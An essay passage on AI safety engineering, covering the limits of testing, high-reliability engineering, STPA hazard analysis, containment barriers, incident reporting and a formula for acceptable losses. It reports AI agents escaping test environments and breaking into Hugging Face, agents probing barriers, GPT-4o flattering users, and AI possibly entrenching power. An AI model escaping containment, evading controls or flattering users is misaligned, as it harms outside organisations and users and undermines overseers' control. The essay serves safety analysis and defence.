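Failures in use can depend on each other too, as they did when the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries.

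Testing can find common faults, but it is a poor way to rule out rare ones. For rare and serious failures, a developer needs another reason for confidence, such as a barrier that works whatever the model does, or an understanding of the model good enough to predict its behaviour.

### Why developers cannot do without experiments

Engineers who build things that must work the first time rely on that kind of understanding. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes describes how they get it. He used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument for a probe that flew through the Sun's corona.

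These engineers know exactly what their device should do in every situation they care about and what conditions it will face, such as heat and vibration. They can calculate from the properties of its parts that it will work. When they test it, they compare detailed measurements with their predictions, because a mismatch may reveal something they left out, even if the device passes.

Frontier developers cannot work this way at present. Byrnes imagines an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos instructions in 1994 for running a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented it. The AI would likewise be valuable because nobody had to specify its work in advance.

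Byrnes was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering professions and to write hundreds of pages on how AI should behave and how much error is acceptable. One reader pointed out that developers already write long specifications for their models. But these mostly record what a developer wants, whereas engineers in other fields also have good reason to expect that their device will meet its specification. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, for example, and GPT-4o flattered its users anyway.

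Without such a theory, developers have to experiment. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how much Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage depended on facts about actual systems. The analysis took six months, needed information from hundreds of people, and examined nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Working with real deployments exposed important constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

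Some people make a broader case for learning from use because they expect AI to be a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, which organisations will take decades to absorb. They think most of the danger comes from how people use a system, which nobody can foresee in detail, and that organisations will not trust AI with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. They conclude that society should get better at noticing and limiting harm, and put less effort into predicting it.

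A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. Use in hospitals revealed the problem, as this view would predict, but someone could have found it before then by asking when each piece of information would become available.

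The view fits many chatbot problems, which appeared only after people started using chatbots in unexpected ways. But it fits the 2026 escapes poorly, because they happened before any organisation had decided to trust the agents with anything important.

Byrnes does not conclude that trial and error will be enough, either. He expects a time when AI systems spread around the world and get a chance to entrench their power permanently, and they will have to behave well the first time they get that chance. Gradual progress would not remove the problem. If you feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, testing one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth would be reassuring only if you had a theory of how ignition depends on yield.

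A reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks first. Byrnes thought this was better than nothing, but compared it to a car that works 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and might fail nearly every time at high speed in cold rain. He believes advanced AI needs high-reliability engineering that is far beyond what anyone can do now, and says he does not know how to get there.

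### Where does the system end?

A safety engineer could reply that developers should at least begin the analysis, even if nobody can finish it. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that it is clear how to begin. Long knows the methods, as a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York.

Engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system they want to make safe. They overlook dangers they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually covering its intended use but not deliberate attacks. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a very capable AI system immediately runs into the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals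 are.

The break-in at Hugging Face raises the first of these problems. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks what the agent was. It could have been the trained model, one running copy of it, a copy together with its memory and tools, or the whole group of copies that exchanged messages. What engineers should fix depends on the answer. If the agent was a single copy, they should change how it responds to an impossible task. If it was the group, they should also examine how the copies communicated.

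Harms are also hard to define. Carlucci and colleagues found that some researchers use "loss of control" to mean a permanent and irrecoverable loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. California's law and the European code of practice both require developers to consider this risk, but neither defines it completely enough to apply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists defining a system's purpose as a subject that needs research. In November 2026 the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the regulation of AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

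### What engineers can specify

Safety engineers have a good partial answer in STPA. The method starts from losses and the constraints that would prevent them, so it does not need a full description of what the system will do. A reader of Byrnes's essay gave the example of equipment that lightning must never strike. Its designers can treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, without having to predict where lightning will strike.

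The same reasoning works for a hacking test. The loss is damage to another organisation's computers. The hazard is that a model with strong hacking abilities and without its usual safeguards can reach those computers. An engineer can derive the constraint that nothing in the test environment may connect to the outside, whether or not any model would try to leave. By asking what happens if this isolation fails, the engineer can also identify the need for a second barrier and a monitor, which OpenAI lacked in July 2026.

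The boundary matters less here than Long suggests. An engineer can include everything the company controls in the analysis, which then covers the shared service that the agents took over, however "agent" is defined. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at AISI, takes the same approach and treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of any single part.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, recommends designing security on the assumption that AI agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. It advises developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and limit communication between them to intended channels. Developers can take these measures without knowing what a particular model will try.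 The agencies wrote the advice after the summer's incidents, so it is not evidence that anyone foresaw them, but an engineer could have reached most of it earlier by the same reasoning.

Byrnes had anticipated the suggestion that developers need only specify what an AI must not do. He replied that nobody knows how to make a system reliably obey even "don't break the law". A system that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, and one that reliably follows their spirit doesn't need the list. He is right about rules that a model has to apply to itself. His objection is much weaker against constraints that something else enforces, since a missing network cable keeps a model off the network whether it is well-meaning or malicious.

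Barriers are most useful while developers are training and testing a model, because the model can then work in isolation. An agent that runs a company has to send messages, sign contracts and spend money, and a barrier that stopped it from doing harm with those powers would often stop it from doing its job too. The safety of such an agent depends much more on the model's judgement, which nobody can specify.

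People also have to supply the list of losses. Engineers use STPA to ask systematically how a loss could happen, but engineers who did not think of brain damage as a possible loss would not have found it by analysing leaded petrol. Observation after release therefore remains necessary for losses that nobody has named. Unlike lightning, a capable agent may look for gaps in the barriers, so engineers have to test them against models that are trying to get through.

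### When learning from failure is acceptable

Experiments therefore belong in a hazard analysis, and some of them will fail. A simple calculation shows when a failure in real use is an acceptable way to learn. Suppose a fault causes an average loss of *h* per day. Somebody notices it after *D* days and repairs it after another *R* days. The repair prevents a share *g* of the later losses from the same cause, and the system then stays in use for *T* days. The expected loss is:

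*h* × (*D* + *R*) + (1 − *g*) × *h* × *T*

Suppose a programming assistant sometimes deletes customers' files, costing $10,000 per day. Its developer notices after five days, issues a repair two days later, and keeps the product in service for another year. If the repair prevents 90 percent of later deletions, the total loss is $435,000, most of it after the repair. If the repair prevents 99 percent, the total falls to $106,500. But if the developer takes 180 days to notice the fault, the total is almost $1.9 million even with the better repair.

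The developer can accept a loss like this if it is below a limit set in advance. Because the formula uses averages, there must also be a limit on the harm any single failure can cause. Without one, the first failure could be a catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to repair the system.

A good record cannot establish that limit on damage, because only a disaster could prove it wrong. The limit has to come from the arrangements around the model, such as letting an assistant work only on copies of files or giving an agent a bank account with $500 in it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes an AI system that learns honesty by debating and continues to train while people use it. Its safety argument relies partly on this continued training, and one of the argument's four main claims is the explicit condition that the setting can tolerate some errors.

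The number of failures matters as well as their severity. A company can reasonably learn from 300,000 failures if each gives somebody a wrong cooking time, but not if each reveals a patient's medical records.

Developers can detect a problem quickly only if someone is looking for the right sign, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not looking for signs of distress in its users. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a weakness before it causes a loss. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent breaking its operator's controls. They want developers to decide in advance how they will recognise and score such events.

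Learning about one company's near miss can also help another avoid an accident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that present rules do not ensure that companies hear about each other's near misses. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned about the recent incidents from outside researchers and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers.

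A repair also has to work against more than the failure that prompted it. In the invented model with 1,000 rare faults, 95 separate repairs achieved very little, but repairing a single cause shared by all the faults could have removed them all. Engineers have to investigate, and sometimes experiment, to find such a cause. Anthropic did this with its flawed training exercises, and learned from them without harm to anyone outside the company.

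NIST, NSA and CISA accordingly advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent's work. OpenAI's repairs in early July had not done this well enough. AISI was more cautious after the incident it reported in August, and paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reconsidered the design of its tests and their environments. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September. These were still repairs after a failure, but they covered more than the fault that caused it. AISI also had no product launch that depended on the results.

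Finally, the developer needs time to apply the repair before the losses grow. X took sixteen days to restrict Grok's image editing, which was far too long. If a developer lets people download a model, no repair will reach the copies they already have. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as another of its ten gaps.

Developers can create some of these conditions by giving a model access to important systems in small steps or by waiting longer between releases. A company that replaces its model every few weeks has to estimate *h* again each time, and may not have finished learning from the old model when it releases the new one.

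AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and proposed to develop them with companies and other governments' experts, so that they could later inform formal standards. It does not seek to make them compulsory, and the American agencies' practices are also voluntary. For now, each developer decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for learning from its failures.
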